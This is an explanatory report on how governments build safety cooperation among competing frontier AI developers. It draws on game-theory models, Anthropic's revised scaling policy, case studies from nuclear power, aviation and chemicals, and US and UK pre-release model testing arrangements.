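# How governments build cooperation with AI companies that compete with one another

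## Why competition can weaken safety, and what a government can change

A small number of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. These frontier developers compete for customers, investors, researchers and computing power, and each wants to release its next model before its rivals do. Careful development slows a company down because it must test a model for dangerous abilities, guard it against theft and sometimes hold back a release. A competitor that skips some of this work may take its customers.

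Governments have tried to change that calculation in two ways. They open cooperation channels, which are standing arrangements for companies and an agency to exchange information, access or commitments, and they attach safety and social obligations to the right to build and sell AI. Some channels rest on law and others on voluntary commitments, which are public promises that no law requires a company to make or keep. A recent voluntary commitment is the Joint Commitment, a safety accord that six US companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026. Whether such arrangements help depends on why companies cut corners.

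Competition is usually said to weaken safety through a collective action problem, in which every member of a group would be better off if all of them showed restraint, but each expects to gain by not doing so. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, applied this idea to AI companies in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019). They assume that being first is an advantage, because the leader can lock in customers and secure scarce data, hardware and talent, but they acknowledge that this may be false. In many industries, latecomers do better than pioneers because they can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes. Where that holds, companies have less reason to hurry.

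### Two companies, two games

Suppose two companies are building similar models, and each has to choose between careful and hasty development without knowing what the other will do. The numbers below stand for whatever the companies value, mostly profit, in arbitrary units. Company A's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | B is careful | B is hasty |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | 6, 6 | 2, 8 |
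| **A is hasty** | 8, 2 | 3, 3 |

If company B is careful, company A gets 6 from being careful and 8 from being hasty. If B is hasty, A gets 2 from being careful and 3 from being hasty. Haste is therefore A's dominant strategy, meaning that it gives A more whatever B does. The same is true for B, so both companies rush and get 3 each, when they could have had 6 each by being careful. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

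If both companies publicly promise to be careful, but nobody can check the promises and breaking them carries no penalty, the payoffs in the table don't change. A company that believes its rival's promise is, if anything, more tempted to be hasty, because haste gains it 2 against a careful rival and only 1 against a hasty one.

Suppose an inspector catches a hasty company half the time and fines it. A company that rushes while its rival is careful now expects 8 minus half the fine, which is less than the 6 it would get by being careful if the fine is above 4. Against a hasty rival, a fine above 2 is enough. So with a fine above 4, care is the better choice whatever the rival does. The required fine grows quickly as detection gets worse. If the inspector catches only one violation in ten, the fine must be above 20, more than twice the game's largest payoff. With a fine of 3 and detection half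 the time, a company does better by rushing if its rival is careful (6.5 versus 6), but better by being careful if its rival rushes (2 versus 1.5), so the stable result is one careful company and one hasty one.

Suppose the original table, with no inspector and no fine, had a reward of 5 instead of 8 for rushing past a careful rival, perhaps because customers had grown wary of rushed products. A company would then lose by switching alone, whether both were careful (5 instead of 6) or both were hasty (2 instead of 3). Both outcomes are therefore stable, and a company's best choice depends on what it expects of the other. This is called a stag hunt, after the story of two hunters who can bring down a stag together but only a hare alone. With these numbers, being careful is the better choice if a company thinks its rival is more likely than not to be careful. The companies don't need the threat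 of punishment, but they do need good reason to believe each other, which inspection or a record of kept promises can provide.

### Which game are the companies in?

Much of the disagreement over AI policy is about whether competition between AI companies is a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt, although the people disagreeing don't always put it that way. Talks and pledges without enforcement are useless in a prisoner's dilemma, but they may be most of what is needed in a stag hunt.

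The dispute is sharpest over competition between countries. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models the contest between rival economies as a prisoner's dilemma in which each side cares about its lead over the other, whoever pauses falls behind at once, and both end up doing the least safety work they can get away with. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues instead that a race to superintelligence endangers the winner too, so mutual restraint is the outcome both sides prefer, and even verification that is far from perfect could sustain it. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that racing makes the opponent more likely to race, a drawback that advocates of speed tend to leave out.

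*Cooperating against Catastrophe*, by the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026), is the most careful treatment of competition between companies. They wrote it just after Anthropic's chief executive proposed that frontier developers slow down together. In their model, two firms choose at every moment how fast to develop, from a full stop to maximum speed, while safety research advances at a fixed pace below that maximum. Once the leading firm gets ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. Until a disaster happens, each firm's profit rises with its own progress and falls with its rival's.

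Whether the firms race or hold back depends on how large the risk is. When it is low, racing is an equilibrium and the firms can't sustain lasting restraint. When it is high, restraint is an equilibrium and unconditional racing is not. In between, both are equilibria, as in the stag hunt. In one numerical example, a firm's own progress raises its profit at rate 2, its rival's progress lowers it at rate 1, and safety research moves at half the maximum speed of development. Both racing and restraint are then equilibria when the hazard (roughly, the chance of disaster per unit of time) is between 0.5 and 1. Even at 0.9, a leader that slows down for a rival determined to race ends up about 1.5 percent worse off than if it had raced from the start, and a profit-maximising firm would refuse to accept even that small loss.

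The same industry can be in either game, depending on how dangerous the technology is to the firms themselves. It seems to follow that two executives who disagree about the danger will disagree about which game they are playing, and that a government could move them from one game to the other by publishing credible evidence of risk.

Secrecy also makes restraint harder to sustain. Fudenberg and Koh consider a firm that can hide its internal progress for a while before releasing anything. The longer the delay, the bigger the lead a cheating firm can build before its rival reacts. When the danger is moderate, restraint survives only if the delay stays below a certain length. They suggest that outside evaluators working inside the companies could shorten the delay.

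There is a little evidence on how people behave in such races. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired participants and had them choose each round between safe development, which moved them one step forward, and unsafe development, which moved them a step and a half and paid more immediately but raised their chance of a setback if they won or tied. Among the 338 people in the main analysis, an unsafe move by the rival nearly doubled the odds of an unsafe reply, other things equal. People who copy their rivals in this way look more like stag hunters than like players who rush no matter what. Players who had fallen behind also tended to take more risks. Raising the maximum risk of a setback from 60 to 90 percent made no detectable difference, although the researchers had predicted it would make people more careful.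 Participants' measured appetite for risk made no detectable difference either. The researchers had not planned in advance to analyse the effects of rivals' moves or of falling behind, and the setback in their game hit only the player who had taken the risk, whereas an AI disaster would also harm others.

Anthropic, for example, published the first safety framework in 2023, a policy stating which dangers a developer tests for and what it does when it finds them. The policy implied that Anthropic would pause development if it could not keep the risks acceptable, but in February 2026 the company dropped that language. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) attributes the change to a collective action problem, in which the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace if one developer paused while the others continued. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, point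 out that the old policy had always contained an escape clause in case rivals did not take similar precautions. They worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises, but on balance they preferred an honest policy to a commitment the company would not follow.

Anthropic replaced the pause with a conditional promise. If it has strong evidence that every competitor that has, or is close to having, a highly capable model can contain catastrophic risk, it will match or exceed their precautions, and delay its own development until it does. A sensible player in a stag hunt would act the same way. But Anthropic needs to know what happens inside rival companies to apply this promise, and it admits that it often won't. A government agency with access to all the companies could supply some of that information.

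### What makes cooperation more likely

Askell and colleagues wrote down the condition under which care is worthwhile. Let *p* be the probability a company assigns to its rival being careful. Let *a* be the payoff when both are careful, *b* the payoff to a careful company with a hasty rival, *c* the payoff to a hasty company with a careful rival, and *d* the payoff when both are hasty. Care is the better bet when

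*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b* > *pc* + (1 − *p*)*d*.

If *c* is 8, no value of *p* satisfies the inequality, but if *c* is 5, any *p* above one half does. Each of the inequality's five terms gives one factor that favours cooperation. The examples in the table come from a companion article, OpenAI's *Why responsible AI development needs cooperation on safety* (2019).

| Factor | What it means | Term | Example |
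|---|---|---|---|
| High trust | A company is more confident that its rivals will be careful | *p* | Companies disclose the resources they put into safety |
| Shared upside | Mutual care pays more | *a* = 6 | Early safety norms prevent failures and misuse |
| Low exposure | Being careful alone costs less | *b* = 2 | The EU kept electronics with lead solder off its market, so firms that switched had little to fear from firms that didn't |
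| Low advantage | Rushing past a careful rival pays less | *c* = 8 | A maker of non-standard USB connectors gains little, because they fit few devices |
| Shared downside | Mutual haste hurts more | *d* = 3 | After the Three Mile Island accident, US nuclear operators created a body to evaluate their plants |

Two careful companies will stay careful only if *a* is at least as large as *c*. In the prisoner's dilemma, trust alone can't keep them careful, so somebody has to raise the 6 or lower the 8. Once the 8 is low enough, the remaining obstacle is a lack of trust. A government can address both problems. Fines and entry standards lower the reward for rushing, and inspections give each company reason to believe the others.

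Companies can cooperate on safety and still compete. Askell and colleagues use "cooperate" to mean that a developer maintains an acceptable level of investment in safety, which leaves it free to compete with its rivals on price, quality and research. The distinction matters because some collective action problems between companies are good for everyone else. A price war hurts sellers but helps buyers, and competition law exists partly to stop sellers from agreeing to end it. Cooperation on safety can also be quite narrow. OpenAI and Anthropic briefly opened their models to joint safety testing in 2025 while competing fiercely, according to OODA Loop's *OpenAI co-founder calls for AI labs to safety-test rival models*.

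### When competition rewards safety

Safety can be a selling point as well as a cost. Frazier (2026), in *The AI Frontier Must be Fiercely Competitive*, argues that a corporate customer choosing between two equally capable models will take the safer one, and that insurers and boards of directors will also push for safety because an AI accident would cost them money. For this to work, customers need information about risks and a real choice of suppliers. Frazier thinks the information is improving but choice is further off, and he put OpenAI's share of the consumer market at about 60 percent. In his view, when a few giants dominate the market, products stagnate and officials can easily get too close to the industry. He also grants that having more companies at the frontier could make the worst outcomes more likely, such as theft of a model or loss of control over one.

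*Operational Agency* (2026), a legal study, notes that large technology companies increasingly advertise their safety measures to set themselves apart. It predicts that liability insurers will tie premiums to specific safety practices, as insurers that cover hacking already do.

Formal work supports part of the case. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a supply chain in which one company provides an AI model and several competing firms build products on it. The firms could be, for example, travel agencies whose chatbots may give customers bad legal advice about cancelling a booking. Competition leads the agencies to spend more on preventing such errors than would maximise the industry's total profits. But the company that supplies the model, which is in the position of a frontier developer, may spend too little, because the agencies get part of the benefit of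 its safety work without fully paying for it. The paper does not model catastrophic risks.

That omission limits the counter-view. A travel agency will pay for a chatbot that doesn't embarrass it, but it has much less reason to pay extra for a model that refuses to help a stranger make a pathogen. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes harm to third parties as a market failure. Its example is AI tools that produce sexual images of people without their consent, which harm victims in ways the product's price doesn't reflect. Liability law can make the company pay for some of that harm, but no court can collect more than the company and its insurers can pay, so the company gives too little weight to the largest disasters when it makes decisions.

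*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) explains that reputation gives firms less reason to take care when the public judges an industry as a whole, because a careful firm shares the blame for a careless one's accident. Insurers that examine each developer separately could partly fix this by vouching for the safer ones.

Pharmaceutical companies also gain from reaching the market early, yet competition doesn't drive them to keep lowering their safety standards. Askell and colleagues think this is most likely because regulation, liability and customers have together raised the minimum level of safety to a tolerable one. If they are right, who sets the minimum safety standards for AI companies, and how, matters more than whether those companies compete.

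### Who writes the rules and who enforces them

There are four broad answers, which are easier to understand when applied to one task, such as testing whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon.

- **Self-regulation.** Companies write their own rules and police themselves. A developer decides what to test for, and nobody outside can penalise it for skipping the test.
- **Co-regulation.** A law sets the duty, and companies and officials together work out how to meet it. The law requires developers to assess the danger, and a joint group drafts the methods.
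- **Enforced self-regulation.** A company writes its own safety rules and the state punishes it for breaking them. The developer files its testing plan and pays a fine if it departs from the plan.
- **Command regulation.** The state writes detailed rules and punishes violations. An agency prescribes the test and the pass mark.

Brookings' *With AI, we need both competition and safety* (2024) warns that one careless company can undo the work of the rest under a purely voluntary code, and that nobody enforces such codes. It prefers the models used in finance and electricity. US stockbrokers work under a code that their industry developed and the Securities and Exchange Commission oversees. In electricity, an industry-led group writes policies to prevent blackouts, with oversight from a federal energy regulator.

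Command regulation has the opposite problem, because it requires officials to know as much as the engineers, and in AI they rarely do. Askell and colleagues warn that regulators who can't measure a risk may regulate too strictly or too loosely. AI companies can also often move to another country.

Enforced self-regulation tries to get around this. *Regulatory Theory*, an Australian collection, credits a 1982 article by John Braithwaite with giving businesses a large role in making regulation work while leaving the state to set norms, monitor and enforce. But a company that expects punishment for breaking its own rules has a reason to write weak ones, or to avoid admitting that a strict one applies. A similar incentive arose at Anthropic without the threat of state punishment. Williams and Freund report that the company's old policy gave it a reason not to declare that a model had reached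 a dangerous level of capability, because the declaration would have triggered very costly precautions or a pause.

Whoever writes the rules, an agency must decide how to treat a company that breaks them. The most influential approach is the enforcement pyramid, which Ayres and Braithwaite proposed in their 1992 book *Responsive Regulation*. At the wide base, where most of the work happens, officials explain, advise and appeal to the company's sense of responsibility. If persuasion fails, they move up to warnings, then to fines, and at the narrow top they suspend or revoke the company's licence. *Consequences of Tit‐for‐Tat Enforcement* describes the method as a ladder of sanctions with coercion as the last resort. The harsher sanctions matter even when officials never use them. Braithwaite's own summary, *Responsive regulation*, holds that companies are motivated to solve problems cooperatively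 at the base because they can see that officials are able to escalate.

The pyramid suits an official who doesn't know whether a company is in a stag hunt or a prisoner's dilemma. The official tries persuasion first, and if the company is in a stag hunt, it responds and the official never has to fine it. If persuasion fails, the official learns that the company is in a prisoner's dilemma and moves up the pyramid to penalties.

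Starting with persuasion works only if the agency notices when persuasion has failed and the company believes the agency will use its most severe penalties. A government that depends on a developer for its military or its economy may hesitate to shut that developer down, and the developer will know it. Starting with persuasion also assumes that everyone can survive the first failure, which is reasonable for a mislabelled product but may not be for a model that could help cause a pandemic.

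Regulators who work by persuasion also spend a lot of time with the people they regulate. They rely on those people for information, come to see problems as they do, and may hope to work for them one day. This can lead to regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. AI looks especially exposed because there are few companies, they have most of the expertise, and a lot of money is involved. Capture can also produce strict rules that only the largest developers can afford to follow, which would protect those developers from newcomers. Critics of government-backed slowdowns fear this outcome. Braithwaite's remedy is to include a third party, such as a public interest group, in dealings between the state and business, because he expects money to corrupt the process otherwise.

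### Safety principles and social obligations

Governments ask AI companies to follow safety principles and meet social obligations. Safety principles concern the danger a model may pose, and cover testing it before release, securing it against theft and misuse, and responding when something goes wrong. Social obligations concern how companies bring AI into everyday life, and include labelling AI-generated content, protecting minors, respecting copyright, treating consumers fairly and giving the public access to the technology. Anthropic makes a similar distinction. Its scaling policy covers only catastrophic risks, and it handles other concerns through its usage policy and its research on social effects.

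The two kinds of failure overlap (a chatbot that harms a child is an example of both), but the distinction matters because the games above rest on the assumption that the companies themselves do better when all of them are careful. That is plausible for a disaster that would ruin the whole industry, but less so for copyright, where AI companies as a group might well prefer that none of them paid. If so, they would gain nothing by cooperating to pay authors, however much they trusted each other, and the law would have to create the duty to pay.

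The two kinds also differ in how easily outsiders can check compliance. Anyone can see whether a video carries a label, but only people with inside access can tell whether a company tested a model properly or how well it guards its computers. Safety principles therefore need a channel that gives officials access, which also creates a risk of regulatory capture.

Governments have tried many combinations of these tools, in older industries and in AI, and four questions help compare them. What does the government learn about what happens inside the company? What obliges the company to take part and keep its word? What happens to a company that defects by rushing ahead while its rivals are careful? And what guards against the companies colluding, or the regulator ending up serving their interests?

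## Cooperative regulation in nuclear power, aviation and chemicals

Rivals in three older American industries have cooperated on safety for decades. Nuclear operators inspect one another's plants through a private institute, airlines share safety data with their regulator, and chemical manufacturers adopted a common code of conduct. Nuclear plants and airliners have become much safer. The chemical companies that followed the code cut their pollution no faster than the others, at least in its first years.

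### Nuclear power

In March 1979 part of a reactor core melted at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. Later that year the companies that ran America's nuclear plants founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), a non-profit body that inspects its own members, because they had realised that a serious mistake at one plant could ruin the rest. A federal law, the Price-Anderson Act, also makes operators share the cost of any very large accident. Devanney, a blogger highly critical of federal nuclear regulators, thinks this shared liability is what pushed them to act. Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* draws on more than a hundred interviews to describe the appalling safety practices before the accident and how INPO helped change them.

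The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) explains its methods in a chapter it wrote for the *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2026), a report by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors. INPO's 22 members include every company licensed to build or run a commercial nuclear plant in the United States. Their dues pay for most of its budget of about $110 million. Utilities lend INPO some of its staff for 18 to 24 months at a time, and INPO expected them to lend about 650 more people for short assignments in 2025.

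A team visits each plant about every two years. Large reviews, which have usually involved 18 to 25 specialists, alternate with smaller visits. The inspectors watch operators handle simulated emergencies, examine maintenance and training, and compare what they see with industry standards that often go beyond the law. They give the plant a score from 1 to 5 and explain the results to the utility's chief executive in person. Between visits, INPO collects operating data every month and decides how closely to supervise each plant. INPO executive Jeff Place told Gallier (2026), in *Jeff Place on INPO’s strategy for industry growth*, that just under 70 percent of the plants it oversees needed only the lightest supervision in January 2026.

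A utility that ignores a poor result faces growing pressure from its peers. INPO's chief executive first speaks to the utility's chief executive, who may then have to appear before INPO's board, which consists mainly of the heads of other utilities. INPO can also go to the utility's own directors and, as a last resort, suspend its membership. INPO also gives its reports to Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, the utilities' collective insurer, and a poor result can raise what a member pays. Devanney believes a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insurance.

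NRC inspectors check whether plants comply with federal rules, and the agency can shut a plant down. When INPO discovers a violation, it tells the utility to report it, and makes sure the NRC finds out if the utility doesn't. According to King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, INPO had twice shown the NRC its assessment of a plant by 2000, and the NRC ordered a shutdown in one of those cases. They quote Rees's description of the NRC as a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". The two bodies co-regulate training. A federal rule requires plants to train their staff properly, an industry accrediting board judges each programme, and the NRC reviews the process every year. Five board members decide each case, and three of them must come from outside the utilities.

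INPO keeps its plant reports confidential so that staff will speak frankly to inspectors, but this makes it hard for outsiders to judge how well the system works. By 2030, INPO wants to halve the number of "consequential events", its term for mishaps that can precede more serious ones. Its chapter, dated January 2025, described this goal as "proving to be challenging", but Place said a year later that the industry had beaten its target every year. The event reports that might explain the difference are on a website that only members can use.

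The industry's overall record is impressive. The median American plant is now available to produce more than 93 percent of its full output, and workers' collective radiation dose is close to its all-time low. It is unclear how much of this is due to INPO, because every operator joined, leaving no non-members for comparison, and the NRC also tightened its own rules after the accident. The industry also controls its own inspector through INPO's board. An advisory council of 10 to 15 people from outside the industry reviews INPO's work, but the NRC's separate inspections of the same plants are probably the stronger protection against capture.

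### Aviation

In 1997 two national commissions recommended cutting the US aviation accident rate by 80 percent within ten years. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) adopted the goal in April 1998, according to Congress's auditors at the GAO. To help reach it, the FAA and the industry formed the Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST), which looks for dangers before they cause accidents. Airlines, manufacturers and others contribute records to a shared data programme, and CAST uses the data to choose safety measures for airlines to adopt voluntarily. By 2018 the programme covered operators responsible for 99 percent of US commercial airline flights.

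The FAA's *Out Front on Airline Safety* (2018) describes a problem with an alarm that warns pilots when they are flying too close to the ground. Voluntary reports showed that it sometimes sounded when there was no danger, and that pilots were starting to discount it. Analysts worked out the cause, the Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST) designed two fixes, and pilots then reported fewer false alarms. A single airline, seeing only its own few cases, might have dismissed them as bad luck.

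Pilots and mechanics report their mistakes because the FAA generally doesn't punish honest ones. In 2017 an airline crew landed on a taxiway instead of the runway at an airport without a control tower. The crew reported the error and explained that they could see only the taxiway lights. A flooded electrical box had put out the runway lights, and the crew's openness allowed the airport to quickly remove a hazard that might have misled other crews.

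The FAA gives up small penalties to learn about many more mistakes. It keeps severe penalties, which can include taking away an airline's right to fly, for reckless or deliberate violations and for companies that refuse to fix problems.

Federal law lets the FAA keep voluntary safety reports from the public. The FAA's *Notice of Proposed Order Designating U.S. Aviation Safety Team* (2025) would extend that protection to information shared through a newer body that coordinates the Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST) and similar groups. The protection would exclude evidence of possible crimes, falsification and reckless conduct, but it would cover records of which companies had adopted the recommended safety measures, so passengers could not use them to choose a careful airline. FAA inspectors do follow up with airlines, and may watch a carrier more closely if it hasn't considered a risk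 that CAST identified.

The FAA reports that the risk of death in US commercial aviation fell by 83 percent between 1998 and 2008. It credits the Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST) along with new aircraft, regulations and other work. CAST's own effect is hard to isolate because there is no comparable group of airlines that operated without it. The figure also doesn't quite match CAST's original goal, which was for fatal accidents per flight hour and had a 2007 deadline. CAST then aimed to halve the risk between 2010 and 2025.

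Data sharing helps only if somebody acts on the data. In January 2025 an Army helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington's Reagan National Airport, killing 67 people. The National Transportation Safety Board's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026) reports that the FAA had data on repeated close encounters between helicopters and airplanes there, but did not analyse the danger well enough or act in time. The FAA also ignored recommendations from local air traffic controllers. The board investigates accidents independently of the FAA, so it could publish these failings.

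The FAA cooperates with aircraft manufacturers in a riskier way, authorising some of their employees to certify parts of a new airliner on its behalf because it doesn't have enough engineers to check every part itself. Boeing employees did much of this work for the 737 MAX while Boeing was competing with a new Airbus model. The plane had new software that could push its nose down because of a faulty reading from a single sensor. This happened on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people in total. Boeing later admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about the software. In December 2020 Congress required the FAA to approve the individual employees who certify aircraft for it, and made it illegal for their managers to interfere with that work.

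A pilot who reports a mistake under the FAA's programmes loses little and may prevent an accident, but a Boeing employee who found a serious fault in the 737 MAX could have delayed an important product and angered the people who decided on promotions. Safety staff at frontier developers are in a similar position to the Boeing employee when they test a model that their employer wants to release.

### Chemicals

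In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Other chemical companies suffered too, because most Americans didn't distinguish one chemical company from another. The share of the public with a favourable view of the industry fell from 30 percent in 1980 to 14 percent in 1990. Nash observes that trade associations have imposed environmental codes on their members only in industries that people consider untrustworthy or inherently unsafe.

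The main US chemical trade association, now the American Chemistry Council, launched a code called Responsible Care in 1989. Members had to adopt ten principles and more than 100 management practices, but they set their own targets. For example, they had to keep reducing waste, but the code didn't specify by how much, and King and Lenox point out that a company might have complied by using less office paper. Each year a company graded its own progress and its chief executive signed the result. One of the association's board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a persistent offender but had never done so.

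King and Lenox's 2000 study tested whether this was enough. They used federal records of toxic emissions between 1987 and 1996 from 3,606 chemical facilities, which belonged to about 1,500 companies. About 130 companies were in Responsible Care in 1990 and 160 in 1996. Because members tended to be large, they owned about a third of the facilities.

A pound of one chemical can be far more dangerous than a pound of another, so King and Lenox weighted 246 chemicals by the size of spill that must be reported as an emergency. One pound of a highly toxic substance with a one-pound limit counted as much as 5,000 pounds of rubbing alcohol. Large plants also pollute more than small ones, so for each type of plant and each year they estimated the emissions to expect from a plant with *s* employees:

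*E\** = *α* + *β*₁*s* + *β*₂*s*²

A plant that emitted more than *E\** was dirtier than similar plants of its size. King and Lenox combined these scores for each company and tracked the results from year to year.

They found that companies with relatively dirty plants were more likely to belong to Responsible Care. In their basic comparisons, members improved more slowly than non-members. The difference was no longer statistically significant when they compared each company or plant with its own earlier record. But that test could measure the effect of membership only in companies that joined or left during the period, and most members had belonged from the start. The safest reading is that Responsible Care didn't make its members improve faster, but it's unclear whether it slowed them down.

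The industry as a whole reduced its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half. After 1990 non-members improved faster than before while members didn't, perhaps because campaigners turned their attention to companies outside the scheme. The study is also limited because members may have reported their pollution more carefully, which would make them look dirtier, and because the code covered more than emissions.

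King and Lenox suggest that Responsible Care could work as a smoke screen. If customers and neighbours can't tell members apart, a careless company benefits from the reputation that careful ones have earned. In the prisoner's dilemma of the previous section, that raises the reward for being hasty while others are careful, when a safety scheme should lower it.

In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King recounts that after some initial resistance the chemical industry replaced the programme's leaders, introduced independent checks and created a way to discipline companies that fell short. He says later research found members more likely to have management systems that reduced toxic waste. He also repeats the original study's finding that members improved more slowly, but leaves out the caution the study attached to it.

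Outside certification became compulsory in 2005. In *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, Li, Khanna and Vidovic studied accidents at 1,136 facilities between 1996 and 2010. They found no statistically significant difference between the change at members' facilities after 2005 and the change at other companies' facilities. Serious accidents are rare, so the study may have missed a modest benefit. The auditors may also have been checking the wrong thing. The American Chemistry Council's *Measuring Our Progress to Enhance Our Performance* describes their job as confirming that companies meet the programme's requirements, but a plant can be dangerous even if the company running it has all the right procedures.

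### What held the schemes together

| | Nuclear power | Airlines | Chemicals before outside certification |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who can spot a careless company** | INPO's teams and NRC inspectors | FAA inspectors and employees who report mistakes | Mainly the company itself, though some emissions data are public |
| **What the company risks** | Pressure from peers, higher premiums, suspension, an NRC shutdown | More inspections, loss of its right to fly | Expulsion, which the association never used |
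| **What rivals lose when it fails** | Public trust and a share of a large accident's cost | Some public trust | Public trust and freedom from stricter rules |

A shared reputation seems to give companies a good reason to start a scheme but to do little to make them comply with it. Chemical companies knew that the public would blame all of them for one company's accident, yet this didn't make members improve faster than non-members. King and Lenox note that a trade association can protect its members' reputation by changing what people think instead of what companies do. A fishing cooperative can't protect its members that way, because they go hungry if they overfish, whatever the public thinks.

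A successful scheme may weaken the motive behind it. Barnett and King found signs that Responsible Care reduced the harm that member companies' troubles did to the rest of the industry. That reduction also gave the other companies less reason to worry about a careless member.

The main difference between nuclear power and chemicals is that a badly run nuclear plant faces inspectors who can recognise the problem and a regulator that can close it. King and Lenox think self-regulation may need penalties from "informed outsiders", who know enough to judge a company and have no stake in protecting it. A trade association can't easily impose such penalties, partly because competition law often restricts how companies may punish a competitor. A government agency doesn't face that restriction. INPO tries to keep cooperation separate from commercial matters. Its members don't share power market data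 through it, and it expects them not to use what they learn to gain a competitive advantage.

Three cases can't prove that penalties explain the different results, because nuclear power also had far fewer companies and less competition. The cases suggest that secrecy is less of a problem than it first appears. INPO and the FAA both promise confidentiality to learn more, and this seems to work when someone with real power sees the information or can inspect separately.

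### How far AI resembles these industries

There are even fewer frontier developers than nuclear operators, which should help them cooperate. King and Lenox cite the economist Mancur Olson, who argued that small groups find cooperation easier because one or two members may value the result enough to contribute more than their share. But nuclear operators need a licence and insurance, and both help to make them comply. A US company needs no licence to train a frontier model, so a developer could leave a similar scheme if it disliked its score. Brookings wants an AI safety scheme in which the market rewards companies for exceeding the minimum standard. INPO's effect on insurance premiums shows how this could work, if AI companies need the insurance.

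The nuclear industry was also lucky that Three Mile Island frightened every operator without any confirmed deaths, and that the operators then had time to build the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). If the AI industry waits for a comparable warning, the accident that provides it might do more harm.

AI changes much faster than nuclear power. A reactor runs for decades, so what an inspector learns is still useful at the next visit two years later. A frontier developer may replace its best model several times in that period. INPO's monthly data collection would suit AI better, and outside assessors who work inside the companies might too.

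Measurement looks like a more serious obstacle. Nuclear operators can count emergency shutdowns, airlines can count deaths, and chemical companies can weigh what they release. AI researchers have no agreed way to measure whether one model is safer than another, especially for the worst dangers, which haven't happened yet. Without one, an AI scheme could easily end up like Responsible Care, with auditors confirming that companies follow procedures whose effect on safety nobody knows.

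AI companies also have more to hide from one another than electric utilities do. Regulation long protected utilities from competition, and even now they compete only in some areas. The start-ups that design new reactors are much more like AI companies than INPO's established members are. They have investors to satisfy and inventions to protect, and INPO is finding it harder to work with them. It is drawing up non-disclosure agreements so that it can talk to some of them, and Place told Gallier that INPO has communicated little with others, many of which make very small reactors.

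Foreign competitors are a further difficulty. INPO runs the Atlanta centre of the World Association of Nuclear Operators, which the industry founded after the Chernobyl disaster. The centre's members include two Chinese companies, and its staff visit an advanced reactor in China several times a year. Operators in rival countries can evidently cooperate on safety, although INPO reports that increasingly complex US export controls have reduced what it shares abroad. But unlike the two countries' power plants, American and Chinese AI developers compete with each other for users around the world. A Chinese developer that stayed out of an American safety scheme could take business from the companies that joined, and they could not suspend the Chinese developer or raise its premiums.

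## Government testing of AI models before release

Pre-release testing, in which government specialists examine a new model before the public can use it, is the closest AI equivalent to INPO's plant reviews. The main testers are Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and a small body in the US Commerce Department now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The European Commission has a legal power to evaluate models, but AISI and CAISSI depend on developers agreeing to give them access.

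### How the testers got access

Britain founded its institute in 2023, around the time of the first global AI safety summit, and the United States announced its own the same week. The Biden administration also planned to require developers to report their safety test results under the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that gives presidents some control over private industry (Boak, *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act*, 2024). President Trump revoked the order behind that plan in January 2025, which left only the voluntary arrangements.

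In the United States, testing before release rests on agreements with individual companies. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first two in August 2024, and US officials have since renegotiated both to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. Google, Microsoft and xAI signed in May 2026, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. By then the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which is part of NIST, had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* concluded that every major American frontier lab was now taking part, although Meta was not among the five signatories.

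CAISSI has a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's.

### How a test runs

In June 2026 Trump created a second way for the US government to test AI models, alongside CAISI's agreements. His executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, told several agencies to design a voluntary framework for examining the most capable models.

1. The developer decides whether to take part. If it isn't sure that the framework covers its model, it can ask, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides. The agency uses a classified benchmark, a standard set of tasks that measures hacking ability.
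2. The developer gives officials access. They want a version as close to launch as possible rather than an early one, according to Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*. Under CAISSI's agreements, a developer may also supply a copy with its safeguards reduced or removed, as Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026) explains. Testers can then see what the model is able to do, and not just what it agrees to do.
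3. Officials have up to 30 days. During that time the model stays in a high-security environment that logs who uses it, and the developer's own employees reportedly have limited access.
4. Officials run their tests. The new framework concentrates on hacking. AISI looks for help with biological threats as well, and CAISSI has an interest in chemistry. In October 2026 the company Scale AI published a benchmark for chemical risks through a partnership with CAISSI, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026).
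5. The agencies share their assessments with developers "as appropriate". They have no duty to tell the public anything.
6. The developer decides whether to release the model.

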